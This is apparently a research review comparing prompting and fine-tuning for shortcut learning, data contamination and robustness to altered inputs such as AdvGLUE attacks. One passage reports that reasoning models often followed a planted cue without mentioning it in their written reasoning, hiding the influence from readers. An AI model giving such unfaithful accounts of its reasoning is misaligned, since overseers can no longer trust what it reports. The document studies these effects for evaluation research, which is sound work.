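A prompt can contain a cue by chance, without anyone planting it. Suppose that half of all reviews end with an exclamation mark, whatever their sentiment. In a prompt with four random demonstrations, two per label, the probability that both demonstrations of one label end with an exclamation mark and neither of the others does is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 8. With ten unrelated features of this kind, the chance that at least one matches the labels perfectly is 1 − (7/8)¹⁰, or 74%. With 16 demonstrations and the same ten features, the chance is about 0.03%.

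Shortcuts based on rarer features are harder to avoid, because a word that appears in only one demonstration necessarily appears with only one label. Tang and colleagues found that a cue in one of eight demonstrations caused a large loss, even larger than a cue in four of them did. They don't explain the difference, and it may not hold for other models, but it suggests that longer prompts don't entirely remove the problem.

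Demonstrations can also contain a shortcut from their source dataset. Du and colleagues note that entailed hypotheses in NLI data tend to be shorter than neutral ones, because crowdworkers often write entailed ones by deleting words from the premise. Drawing more examples from such a dataset makes the pattern clearer.

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), a different team from the makers of BOSS, tested the effect of ordinary demonstrations in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* They compared prompts without demonstrations to prompts with three random MNLI pairs, using 3,000 HANS items for each of the three heuristics. The figures below are percentage accuracies averaged over the heuristics.

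| Model | Entailment: no demonstrations | Entailment: three | Non-entailment: no demonstrations | Non-entailment: three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.4 | 94.0 | 84.5 | 87.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 65.2 | 93.8 | 60.8 | 23.8 |
| Gemini-Pro | 82.6 | 95.0 | 64.5 | 53.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 53.5 | 76.6 | 82.0 | 63.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 70.1 | 58.6 | 37.3 | 56.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 68.8 | 99.8 | 43.1 | 2.8 |

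With three demonstrations, Llama 2 70B called almost every pair an entailment, as a model relying on the heuristics would. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models acquired biases from the examples. But in several models the gain on entailment pairs offsets most or all of the loss on non-entailment pairs, so the demonstrations may mainly have made the models answer "entailment" more often. Three random MNLI pairs carry three different labels only 22% of the time, and they will rarely include a pair that supports the overlap heuristic. A skewed set of labels, or a general leaning towards one answer, could explain the result even if the models learned nothing about word overlap.

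Asking for reasoning reduced the effect. When the demonstrations included a written analysis and the model had to write one too, Llama 2 70B's accuracy on non-entailment pairs rose from 2.8% to 52.9%, while its accuracy on entailment pairs fell to 75.0%. Yuan and colleagues report that larger models are more prone to shortcuts. This is true of Llama 2 with demonstrations, but GPT-4 was the most accurate model they tested and lost almost no accuracy.

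### Which of two valid rules a model prefers

A model might respond differently to the features of ordinary text than to an artificial cue such as a planted sentence. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) uses pairs of natural features that predict the label equally well. In one of the prompts, every review labelled 1 is a positive film review and every review labelled 0 is a negative restaurant review. The test items include positive restaurant reviews, which should get a 1 if the label stands for sentiment and a 0 if it stands for topic.

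If f(x) is the model's answer to item x and h(x) is the answer that a rule gives, the model's accuracy on that rule is

> accuracy on h = (number of test items with f(x) = h(x)) / (number of test items)

The two rules disagree on every test item and there are only two labels, so the accuracies add up to 100%. A score of 50% on each means the model has no preference for either rule. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations, and the labels were just 0 and 1, which don't indicate what the task is.

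When two features predicted the labels of the examples in a prompt equally well, the original GPT-3 (davinci) and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 both followed sentiment much more often than alternatives such as topic, length, final punctuation or the word "food". Neither model consistently followed one feature when the choice was between the toxicity of a comment and the group of people it mentioned. On NLI, davinci followed lexical overlap instead of entailment on 69.5% of the test items, and text-davinci-002 did so on 39.2%. When the alternative to entailment was the genre of the text, such as government documents or fiction, davinci followed genre on almost 90% of items and text-davinci-002 on 29% to 40%.

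The GPT-3 models' preference for sentiment seems to conflict with Tang and colleagues' results, where a planted sentence often overrode sentiment. The GPT-3 models were more capable than the GPT-2 and OPT-13B models that Tang and colleagues tested. The planted sentence was also a more uniform cue, since it was identical and always came last, while punctuation and length vary more between reviews. Either difference could explain the conflict, and neither study separates their effects.

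The NLI result is more consistent with the view that a model's earlier training determines which rule it follows when several fit the demonstrations equally well. Instruction tuning probably gave text-davinci-002 practice on similar tasks, as Si and colleagues suggest, although its pretraining data also differed. The same demonstrations can therefore be safe with one model but mislead another.

### Balancing the demonstrations

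One remedy is to include demonstrations on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Si and colleagues replaced eight of their 16 demonstrations with such examples, so that the alternative feature no longer predicted the label. Averaged over the tasks other than sentiment, accuracy on the intended rule rose from 39.5% to 52.4% for davinci and from 59.1% to 68.5% for text-davinci-002. Davinci therefore still followed the intended rule only about half the time. A written instruction naming the intended feature raised text-davinci-002's accuracy slightly more, to 71.3%, but davinci's by only 1.6 points.

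Chenglei Si had also led the 2022 study of GPT-3's reliability, which tested balanced demonstrations on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Half of the questions are ambiguous. For example, after a text about an old man and a young man in a phone shop, the question might be who was bad with technology. The right answer is that one can't tell. The other half add the missing information, so one of the two people is the right answer. Si and colleagues gave GPT-3 eight demonstrations of various kinds. The last column is the average of the two before it.

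| Demonstrations | Ambiguous questions (%) | Clear questions (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5 | 43.2 | 51.9 |
| Balanced mix of both kinds of question | 96.8 | 76.0 | 86.4 |
| Ambiguous only, answered "can't tell" | 99.9 | 13.2 | 56.6 |
| Ambiguous only, stereotyped answers | 2.6 | 97.3 | 50.0 |
| The same, with an added instruction | 96.6 | 51.5 | 74.1 |
| Ambiguous only, answers that contradict the stereotype | 2.5 | 97.0 | 49.8 |

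When all the examples in the prompt had stereotyped answers, GPT-3 almost never answered that it could not tell. Examples that contradicted the stereotypes had the same effect, and left the model about as biased *towards* the stereotypes on ambiguous questions (a bias score of 23.6, against 24.7 with stereotyped answers, where 0 means no bias). Si and colleagues interpret the first result as the model picking up the social bias of its examples. But GPT-3 had apparently learned from both prompts always to name a person, and used its own prior to choose which one.

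The added instruction told the model to treat people equally and to choose the "unknown" option when it lacked information. This raised accuracy on ambiguous questions from 2.6% to 96.6% but lowered accuracy on clear questions from 97.3% to 51.5%, because the model often declined to answer questions it could have answered. Balanced demonstrations did equally well on ambiguous questions and 24.5 points better on clear ones.

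In another of their experiments, GPT-3 did pick up the direction of a bias. WinoBias asks which person a pronoun refers to, in sentences that either match or contradict a stereotype about men's and women's jobs. On the harder type of sentence, a balanced prompt gave 89.2% accuracy where the stereotype was right and 81.1% where it was wrong. With 16 demonstrations that all matched stereotypes, the scores were 93.4% and 42.4%. With 16 demonstrations that all contradicted stereotypes, they were 50.8% and 80.8%, so the model did better where the stereotype was wrong.

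The order of the demonstrations also mattered. The balanced prompt produced an 8.1-point difference when its demonstrations were shuffled, 13.2 points when all the stereotyped ones came last, and 21.0 when all the contrary ones came last. A developer should both balance and shuffle the demonstrations, but can balance them only for shortcuts that someone has thought of.

### The same pattern in a prompt and in a training set

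Yin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Deeper Insights Without Updates*, gave seven open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, tasks with a hidden pattern. They presented the pattern either in up to 32 demonstrations or in 1,600 fine-tuning examples. One of their arithmetic problems is

> (2 + 3) + (−1 − 4 + 5) × (10 + 6 + 2 − 8) = 5

The middle bracket is zero in every example, so a model can skip the multiplication and add 2 and 3. The other tasks had similar patterns in computer code, logical expressions and chains of connected cities.

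ICL beat full fine-tuning in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Mistral-7B scored 90.9% with ICL and 72.5% with fine-tuning on connected cities, and 74.3% and 54.5% on logical expressions. Fine-tuning did better in the other four combinations, all in arithmetic, sometimes by a wide margin. Yi-6B, for example, scored 88.2% with fine-tuning and 48.2% with ICL.

Yin and colleagues then changed the test items so that the pattern no longer held. Changing the 5 in the middle bracket above to a 6 makes that bracket 1 and the answer 15, but a model that has learned to skip the multiplication will still output 5. They report that ICL made better use of the pattern and did better on items that lacked it.

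The experiment does not settle which method is safer, mainly because fine-tuning made only one pass through the data. Yin and colleagues reply that accuracy had stopped improving after about 100 of the 200 training steps. But they showed this for only one model, and their schedule steadily shrank the updates after the first 20 steps, so progress would have slowed anyway. That model, Qwen1.5-1.8B, scored 21.3% on connected cities after fine-tuning, although the answer is always "True" or "False", so it may not have learned even the form of the answer. BERT needed about ten passes through MNLI before its accuracy on HANS stopped rising.

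The pattern is also valid, unlike the planted sentence in a review. Multiplying by zero does give zero, so a model that skips the rest of the calculation is reasoning well if it first checks that the bracket equals zero, and has learned a shortcut only if it skips without checking.

Training can teach a model to rely on a meaningless cue. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained an agent by reinforcement learning to choose between a search engine and a Python interpreter, and added a meaningless tag to the factual questions. When the tag later appeared in mathematics problems, unnecessary searches rose by 19.9 points on one test set and 39.2 on another. Tagging the mathematics problems in training instead caused almost no unnecessary use of Python on one set of factual questions, and an increase of at most 3.8 points on another. During training, the agent improved steadily at the factual questions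 but hardly at all at mathematics, so a model may pick up a cue only from tasks on which it is learning something. Du and colleagues describe a similar tendency in fine-tuning, where reading-comprehension models learned a shortcut in the first few steps and this influenced what they learned afterwards.

This evidence doesn't show whether a cue lowers accuracy more in a prompt or in a training set. Very few examples in a prompt, perhaps only one, can mislead a model. But a cue in a training set is probably worse in practice, because it affects every later use of the model and ordinary test data that contain the same cue will not reveal it. A developer can read a prompt and replace a bad demonstration. Tang and colleagues also detected planted words automatically by masking each word of the prompt in turn and measuring how much the model's answers changed.

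The evidence lacks a comparison of prompting and fine-tuning that uses the same number of examples and a truly spurious cue. Such a comparison would vary both the number of cued examples and the share in which the cue matches the label. Fine-tuning would need enough passes over the examples to learn the task, and each method would need a control with uncued examples. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) counts an answer as shortcut reasoning if it passes the evaluation when the hint or loophole is present but fails once the hint or loophole is removed. This criterion suits both methods.

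### Reasoning models and other recent systems

Most of these experiments used models that answered immediately. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) tested three models that write out long reasoning first: DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B-Preview and a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. In one prompt, a black square marked the right option in every demonstration and a possibly wrong option in the test question. Across all the cues studied, including a professor's opinion, the reasoning models switched to the cued answer about 10% to 30% of the time, although some resisted particular cues. The models changed answers for no apparent reason only 1% to 5% of the time.

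When the square changed an answer, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned its influence in 25% of cases, QwQ in 17% and Gemini in 35%. The best model without such training, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mentioned it in 3%. Someone reading a model's reasoning will therefore miss most of these errors. In one case, Gemini wrote that its own calculation pointed to another option but that the user seemed to want the marked one. That is a reasonable guess about an odd prompt, so not every changed answer means that the model failed to understand the question.

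Recent models can also continue a pattern after correctly describing a break in it. In *Pattern over Pixels* (2026), models had to write code for images in which one of several repeated elements had been altered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models often described the altered element correctly in their reasoning but then gave it the same value as the rest. Models that reasoned for longer did this less often.

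Demonstrations can correct a shortcut that a model brings to a task, as well as introduce a new one. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested models on predicting grades from data that included misleading features. Without demonstrations, several models, including all the Claude models tested, became less accurate as they reasoned for longer, apparently because they focused more on the wrong features. Adding a few solved examples made every model more accurate at any length of reasoning.

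Training has made models follow cues less, but so far it has not taught them to tell helpful cues from misleading ones. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to give the same answer with and without a suggested answer in the prompt. All four training methods made the models follow that cue less, but the benefit was weaker on five other kinds of cue, including misleading squares and wrong answers in the demonstrations. The benefit also depended on the cue's position, and two of the methods removed less than a tenth of the errors when it came at the end of the prompt, where Tang and colleagues had found cues to be most harmful. After training, the models were about as unwilling to follow the suggested answer when it was correct as when it was wrong.

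## Whether the models had already seen the test sets

A high score on shifted data is evidence of robustness only if the test items are new to the model. SQuAD has been public since 2016, and HANS, PAWS and the MRQA datasets since 2019 at the latest. Most of the prompted models in the comparisons came later and were trained on text collected from across the web. BERT, which is often the fine-tuned model in these comparisons, is older than HANS and PAWS, so its pretraining can't have included them. Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data, could therefore have raised the prompted models' scores but not BERT's.

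Suppose a model remembers the answers to a share m of a test set and would score a on those items without that help. Its score is then

> observed score = m + (1 − m) · a

If a model remembers the answers to 20% of the out-of-distribution (OOD) test set and gets 60% of the rest right, it scores 68%. With an in-distribution score of 80%, its robustness gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. If it also remembers 20% of the in-distribution set, that score rises to 84% and the gap is 16 points, so the gap shrinks even when both sets are equally contaminated. Contamination of the in-distribution set alone widens the gap and raises the OOD score that a trend line predicts, so the model looks less robust than it is.

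### Routes into the training data

Test material can reach a model in several forms, and they don't help both methods equally.

| What the training data contain | Possible gain for a prompted model | Possible gain for a fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Test items with labels | Recalls answers, most easily if the prompt resembles the stored text | Recalls answers if fine-tuning keeps the memory and makes use of it |
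| Test items without labels | Familiar wording but no answers | The same |
| Papers that describe the templates | Knows about the trap, which may help if it reasons in writing | Probably little if it answers immediately |
| Other examples of the same task | Practice that it would otherwise lack | Less, because fine-tuning supplies practice anyway |

Labelled copies of test items are common for some benchmarks. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built a search index for 46 terabytes of text and looked for items from 24 benchmarks. In DCLM-baseline, a filtered collection of web text up to 2022, 82.6% of the contaminated items appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format, and 10.9% appeared without an answer. In a web crawl from January 2025, the shares were 58% and 30.2%. These figures are approximate because a language model classified the items. The 24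 benchmarks included SQuAD but not HANS, PAWS or MNLI.

Some of these copies came from blogs and papers that quoted a benchmark item as an example. HANS is exposed in the same way because McCoy and colleagues' paper gives example pairs, their labels and the heuristic that each one defeats. *Investigating the Effect of Natural Language Explanations on Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) extended the dataset by adding a written explanation to each HANS template, and released the result on GitHub. One premise, "the psychologist by the programmers saw the essayist", has the explanation "the psychologist by the programmers is still the psychologist". A model trained on many such explanations could learn to handle the templates without seeing any original HANS items.

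Training on tasks similar to a test's can distort comparisons between models as much as contamination does, though it is not contamination in the strict sense. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 56 pretrained models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. With equal pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and 19 points higher on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same task data, about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. This reduced the difference between newer and older models to about half a point on both tests.

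A further experiment suggests that memorised items did not cause the newer models' lead. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant lead when researchers scored each answer by the probability the model gave it as a continuation. They led by 12.0 and 11.4 points when the same questions had lettered options. Memory of the questions should have helped in both formats, so the newer models were probably better at multiple choice.

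A prompted model's score depends partly on how much earlier training it had on similar examples, whereas fine-tuning gives every model that training. A recent commercial model that does well on NLI from a prompt may already have trained on many NLI examples, which would make it effectively a fine-tuned model.

### What equal size rules out

In a size-matched comparison, both methods start from the same pretrained weights and therefore the same contamination, so it seems that contamination can't favour prompting unless fine-tuning overwrites what the model remembers. This doesn't hold when researchers compare different models, which may be contaminated to different degrees. In Si and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuned BERT scored 40.1% on PAWS and GPT-3 scored 73.7%. If GPT-3 would otherwise have matched BERT's score, it would have needed to remember the answers to about 56% of the items to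 reach 73.7%. There is no evidence that it did, but the comparison can't rule it out.

An experiment by Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, shows that equal weights do not guarantee equal benefit. They pretrained BERT on Wikipedia mixed with labelled examples from SST-5, a set of film-review sentences with five grades of sentiment. The mixture included half of the test items and left out the other half. They then measured the advantage on the included ("seen") items twice:

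> mem = accuracy(seen) − accuracy(unseen), before fine-tuning
> expl = accuracy(seen) − accuracy(unseen), after fine-tuning

To measure mem (memorisation), they had the pretrained model fill in the label after the text, much as a zero-shot prompted model does. To measure expl (exploitation), they first fine-tuned the model on the SST-5 training set. The two quantities therefore estimate how much the same contamination helps prompting and fine-tuning. The next table gives them in percentage points for the smaller BERT.

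| Pretraining | mem | expl |
|---|---|---|
| 200 copies of the SST-5 data, 60 million tokens of Wikipedia | 60 | almost 40 |
| 100 copies, 60 million tokens, weight updates based on two examples at a time | 49 | 14 |
| 100 copies, 600 million tokens | 15 | less than 1 |

In all three cases, contamination helped the model more before fine-tuning than after it. In the last row, comparing the two methods would have given prompting an advantage of about 14 points on contaminated items, even though the models were the same size. The scores would be the same whether fine-tuning erased the memory or left it intact but unused.

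Whether expl or mem was higher depended on when the SST-5 data appeared in pretraining. When the data came in the first third, expl reached 17 points and exceeded mem. When they came in the last third, expl disappeared while mem stayed relatively high. Exploitation also varied with the random settings of fine-tuning, and two of the three settings with the most exploitation of seen items were among the three worst on unseen items.

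These models were small, and 100 copies is probably far more than most test sets have. Magar and Schwartz also prompted the model in the exact format used in pretraining, which probably made recall easier. But they cite work showing that models like BERT memorise about a tenth as much as models that predict the next word, so the effects could be larger in the GPT family.

The size-matching argument therefore needs the stronger condition that neither method makes better use of the memorized test items. Contamination probably didn't matter much for prompting in Mosbach and colleagues' comparison, because most of their prompted OPT models scored near chance on HANS and so can't have recalled many answers. Contamination is a more serious concern where prompting did better than fine-tuning, as in Stacey and colleagues' study. Their fine-tuned models may have lost some general skill at inference,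 but they may also have lost access to memorized test items.

### Searching the training text

The most direct check is to search the pretraining data for runs of words from the test set, called n-grams, where n is the number of words or tokens in the run. Xu and colleagues used runs of 50 characters instead. For each test item, they computed

> η = (number of its 50-character runs found in the corpus) / (number of runs in the item)

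and counted the item as contaminated if η was at least 80%. For SQuAD, this gave 2.8% of items in the Pile, an open collection of training text from 2020, and 40.1% in DCLM-baseline. The figures for two web crawls from early 2025 were 2.7% and 33.0%, so a model's exposure can depend heavily on which crawls its developer used.

For reading-comprehension datasets, Xu and colleagues searched for the passages but not the questions. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so a match may mean only that a corpus contains the article. Training on the article gives a model more information about the subject but does not necessarily expose it to the question or the answer. The search also requires an exact match, so it can miss copies with different capitalisation or a reworded phrase.

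Finding matches doesn't establish that they raised the score. Researchers usually then compare the score on the full test set with the score on the items that have no matches. Brown and colleagues did this for GPT-3 and also inspected datasets with many matches but almost no effect on scores. Most of these matches were false positives or did not give away the answer. The exception was LAMBADA, where a model must supply a missing word. It seemed to have substantial real contamination, but the score on clean items was within 0.5% of the full score. Brown and colleagues caution that the clean items might be easier, which would hide an inflated score on the others.

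Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, applied this method to HANS. They trained 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models from scratch on 2 trillion tokens, using Meta's Llama 3 architecture. For each test item, they calculated the share of its tokens that fell within eight-token sequences also found in the training data. They found little or no HANS material in the training data, but some overlap for large parts of MNLI and SNLI and for almost every item in Adversarial NLI (ANLI), which people wrote to make strong models fail. The overlap probably came from the premises, which the makers of these datasets took from public text.

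To measure the effect, Madaan and colleagues used the estimated performance gain:

> gain = accuracy(all items) − accuracy(items below a chosen level of overlap)

The gain was close to zero on every dataset except ANLI, where it jumped at the strictest threshold. Madaan and colleagues attribute the jump to noise, because very few ANLI items counted as clean at that threshold. The smaller model's result is uninformative, however, because in this training run the model never rose above chance on HANS, MNLI or SNLI, and so had no inflated score to detect.

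HANS is also hard to find with this kind of search because its sentences are short. In the extended version with explanations, premises average 8.8 tokens and hypotheses 4.4. An eight-token match must therefore cover nearly all of a typical premise, and a typical hypothesis is too short to match alone. A 13-word search like the one used for GPT-3 would match a typical example only if both sentences appeared side by side. The search by Madaan and colleagues should still have found a complete copy of HANS, since many premises are long enough, but it would probably have missed new sentences made from the same templates.

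No one appears to have published a search for HANS or PAWS in the training data of models from 2025 or 2026. Outsiders couldn't carry out such a search for closed models. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* notes that the developers of GPT-4 and Claude 3 disclosed nothing about their training sets.

Zero-shot scores give weak, indirect evidence against memorisation of HANS. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that the model was at chance on HANS without demonstrations but improved greatly with them. The Llama and Mistral models in Madaan and colleagues' study also did poorly without demonstrations and much better with even one. A model that had memorised many labelled HANS items should have beaten chance without demonstrations. The evidence is weak because a model might have memorised the answers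 but need a demonstration of the format to retrieve them.

### Asking the model to complete an item

When the training data are secret, researchers can test whether a model reproduces test items. In *Time Travel in LLMs*, Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the first part of an item, its label, and the names of its dataset and split (such as the test set). They asked the model to finish the item exactly as it appears in the dataset. For an NLI item, the model received the first sentence and had to supply the second. A control prompt asked for a suitable second sentence without naming the dataset.

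They tried two decision rules on samples of ten items. The first rule counts a dataset as contaminated if completions are significantly closer to the original when the prompt names the dataset. In the second, GPT-4 compares the completions with the originals, and one exact match or two near matches are enough to count the dataset as contaminated. The second rule agreed with human judges in all 14 cases for GPT-4 and 13 of 14 for GPT-3.5. The first agreed in 7 to 13 cases, depending on the model and the measure of similarity.

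The judges concluded that GPT-4 had seen both the training and validation parts of WNLI, a small NLI dataset, but only the training part of RTE. Their high agreement is weak evidence about the models' training data, because they read the same completions and applied the same matching rule. Golchin and Surdeanu provide better support with a test in which they deliberately trained GPT-3.5 on items from three datasets, including RTE. The model then reproduced at least one item from each dataset exactly.

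A sample of ten can easily miss partial contamination. If a model can reproduce 5% of a dataset, the chance that ten random items include none of those is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A model may also remember an item but refuse to repeat it. An earlier method, prompting the model for the first items of a dataset, never gave a clear result for GPT-4, probably because of filters against reproducing copyrighted text.

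HANS has the opposite problem, because a model can guess its hypotheses. If the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge" and the label is non-entailment, "The actor paid the judge" is an obvious completion. Naming HANS in the prompt makes the guess easier for a model that has read about the dataset, even if it has never seen the item. The control prompt can't correct for this because it doesn't name HANS.

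A later method may suit HANS better. *Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2025) asks the model to pick the original item from a list that also includes three versions with changed words. In ordinary text, a model might choose the original because it reads more naturally, but replacing "judge" with "lawyer" in a HANS sentence usually sounds just as natural. A consistent preference for the original HANS items would therefore be good evidence that the model had memorized them.

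### Comparing old items with new ones

Another approach is to test the model on old items and on similar ones written after its training ended. The comparison can use accuracy or perplexity, a measure of how surprising a model finds a text:

> perplexity = exp(average loss per token)

If a model predicts benchmark passages much better than fresh text of the same kind, it may have memorised them. *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (2023) found this pattern in GPT-3 and three LLaMA models for passages from SQuAD 2.0 and two other question-answering sets, though the signs were weaker in the smallest model. *LatestEval* (2023) found that small models had not memorised SQuAD 2.0, but signs of contamination grew with model size.

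Low perplexity on a passage doesn't show that the model knows the answers to the questions about it. Fresh articles may also be harder to predict because they mention new people and events, which would make the older passages look memorised. Accuracy on new questions is more relevant, provided they are as difficult as the old ones. The models tested by Miller and colleagues, and later by Awadalla and colleagues, scored nearly as well on Miller and colleagues' new Wikipedia questions as on SQuAD. Memorised SQuAD answers therefore probably contributed little to those results, although the new questions had been public for two years when Awadalla and colleagues used them.

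### What the remedies give up

HANS is easy to regenerate, because a program can fill the same 30 templates with other nouns and verbs. New items would remove any advantage from having memorised the old ones, but not from familiarity with the templates. McCoy and colleagues raised BERT's score to 100% with HANS-like training data that contained none of the test items. Testing for familiarity with the templates requires new sentence structures, which may be harder or easier than the old ones. PAWS would be more expensive to replace, since people have to judge each pair.

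Researchers can also build tests from text published after a model's training. *LatestEval* does this, and models predicted its text about as well as new Wikipedia articles, or less well. Each new generation of models needs new tests, which makes results from different years hard to compare. Using recent text also doesn't rule out practice on similar tasks, since a model may have trained on thousands of reading-comprehension questions about other articles.

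Synthetic languages like those of Ghosh and colleagues rule out memorised test items by construction, but they also remove meaning. A result about strings of digits may not carry over to sentences, and in their study the results on digit strings did not match those on MNLI.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend training every model on the same task data before testing it. For NLI, researchers could train all the models on one dataset and then compare prompting with fine-tuning on another. The training data need not closely resemble the test, because training on multiple-choice questions for MMLU also removed the newer models' lead on ARC and HellaSwag. But the prompted models would then also be fine-tuned, and the training could teach them the shortcuts that HANS tests for.

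### An experiment on HANS

To find out whether contamination can explain prompting's apparent robustness on HANS, researchers could extend Magar and Schwartz's design to a current open model with known pretraining data. They would first search those data for HANS and related material, then split the HANS items at random into two halves, keeping templates and labels balanced. Copies of the model would receive the same further pretraining on ordinary text, with different additions:

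- nothing related to HANS
- one half of HANS without labels
- the same half with labels, in one, ten or a hundred copies
- papers and explanations that describe the templates
- labelled sentences from the same templates with other nouns and verbs

The researchers would then apply both methods to every copy, using the same MNLI examples, and test each on the seen half, the unseen half, a regenerated set and a set with new sentence structures. The quantity of interest for memorised items is

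> D = [P(seen) − P(unseen)] − [F(seen) − F(unseen)]

where P is the accuracy of the prompted model and F that of the fine-tuned one. If D is clearly above zero, contamination favours prompting even at equal model size. Both halves come from the same templates, so D can't detect an advantage from the papers or the regenerated sentences. For those, the researchers would compare each copy's scores on HANS with the scores of the copy that saw nothing related to it, separately for prompting and fine-tuning.

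A simpler test would show whether existing models have memorised HANS items. Researchers would run each model, both prompted and fine-tuned, on the original 30,000 items and on 30,000 regenerated ones, and score each label separately. Sampling error on the difference would be only about 0.4 points if the items were independent, but items from the same template are not fully independent. If prompting's advantage over fine-tuning were several points smaller on the regenerated items, memorisation would account for the part that was lost. If the advantage were the same on the regenerated items but vanished on new sentence structures of similar difficulty, the model would probably have learned the templates.

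## Altered test inputs: typos, paraphrases and minimal edits

Researchers can also test robustness by altering test items while leaving the training examples or demonstrations unchanged. Some alterations should not affect the answer. In *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT on the questions "What is the best thing in Hong Kong?" and "What are the best things in Hog Kong?" ChatGPT judged them different, although they mean the same thing.

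Other edits, just as small, change the correct answer. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, ask which event came first in the sentence "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut". Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order. An original item and its edited versions make up a contrast set.

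Typos and paraphrases test whether a model is too sensitive to small changes, and minimal edits test whether it is sensitive enough. A model that ignored every small change would never be misled by a typo, but it would miss the difference between "once" and "before".

### How AdvGLUE selected its items

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced AdvGLUE, the usual test of input changes that preserve the correct answer. It covers five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests: SST-2 (film reviews), QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question), QQP, MNLI and RTE. Some of its 14 attack methods find the words that most affect a model's answer and replace them with near-synonyms or misspellings, such as "fo01ish" for "foolish". Others rephrase the sentence or add irrelevant text, such as a random web link or "and true is true".

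Most of these attacks need a target model. Wang, Xu and colleagues used BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models, all fine-tuned on GLUE. They kept an altered item only if all three got it wrong, and rejected word-level attacks that changed more than 15% of the words. Five crowdworkers then labelled each remaining item, and it stayed in the benchmark if at least four chose the original label.

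Only about 10% of the successful attacks survived. In the paper's breakdown, between 60% and 80% of the items failed because they did not fool the other models or changed too many words. Half or more of the rest failed because of human disagreement or changed meanings. The abstract, however, attributes the loss to attacks that changed the meaning or misled human readers.

This selection makes AdvGLUE especially hard for models similar to those it was built to attack. The larger BERT averaged 85.8% on GLUE and 33.7% on AdvGLUE, which is below chance, even though it was trained with different random settings from the BERT under attack. DeBERTa, a later model not used in the selection, fell less, from 92.7% to 60.9%. But ELECTRA, which was not used either, fell from 93.2% to 41.7%, so attacks on one fine-tuned model can transfer well to another.

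The selection procedure was applied to 3,218 of the 4,978 test items. According to Wang, Xu and colleagues, the rest, which contain distracting text or were written by people, did not need it. But RoBERTa scored lower on the items with distracting text (41.9%) than on those with typos (57.2%). Adding a random link seems unlikely to do so much harm, so the items with distracting text may also be largely attacks that had already worked.

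### Prompted models on AdvGLUE

Si and colleagues gave GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) 16 unaltered demonstrations per task and compared it with models fine-tuned on the full GLUE training sets. Figures are percentage accuracies.

| Model | Ordinary items, average | Altered items, average | SST-2, altered | MNLI, altered | RTE, altered | QNLI, altered | QQP, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 91.7 | 51.7 | 58.5 | 45.2 | 45.4 | 52.5 | 57.1 |
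| ALBERT, fine-tuned | 92.2 | 61.6 | 66.8 | 48.0 | 73.0 | 63.8 | 56.4 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 92.9 | 62.1 | 57.9 | 55.5 | 78.9 | 57.9 | 60.4 |
| GPT-3, prompted | 84.2 | 69.3 | 78.4 | 56.4 | 87.7 | 57.4 | 66.7 |

GPT-3 lost 14.9 points on the altered items, while RoBERTa lost 40.0 and DeBERTa 30.8. GPT-3 also had the highest average on these items, but more than half of its lead over DeBERTa came from film reviews. It was less than a point ahead of DeBERTa on MNLI and no better than DeBERTa on QNLI, where ALBERT beat GPT-3 by 6.4 points.

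On RTE, GPT-3 scored higher on the altered items (87.7%) than on the ordinary ones (83.4%). This is probably because the crowdworkers' checks removed ambiguous items and the attacks on the remaining ones had little effect on GPT-3. The alterations themselves are very unlikely to have made the sentences easier to understand.

The way AdvGLUE selects items could give a prompted model a lead like GPT-3's even if prompting offered no protection. Suppose a fine-tuned model and a prompted one both answer the same 100 items correctly. An attack fitted to the fine-tuned model succeeds on 40 of them, and only 10 of those 40 altered texts also fool the prompted model. If the 40 altered texts become the test set, the fine-tuned model scores 0% and the prompted one 75%. But an attack fitted to the prompted model might also succeed on 40 of the original 100 items. The two models would then be equally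 vulnerable, and a test set built from the second attack would favour fine-tuning.

Wang, Hu and colleagues tested an early version of ChatGPT, without demonstrations, on AdvGLUE's public development sets, which have only 78 to 148 items per task. The figures they call attack success rates are error rates, because they correspond to whole numbers of errors out of all the items (14 of 78 on QQP, for example). Subtracting them from 100% gives accuracies of 82.1% on QQP, 75.3% on RTE, 67.8% on MNLI, 65.5% on QNLI and 60.1% on SST-2.

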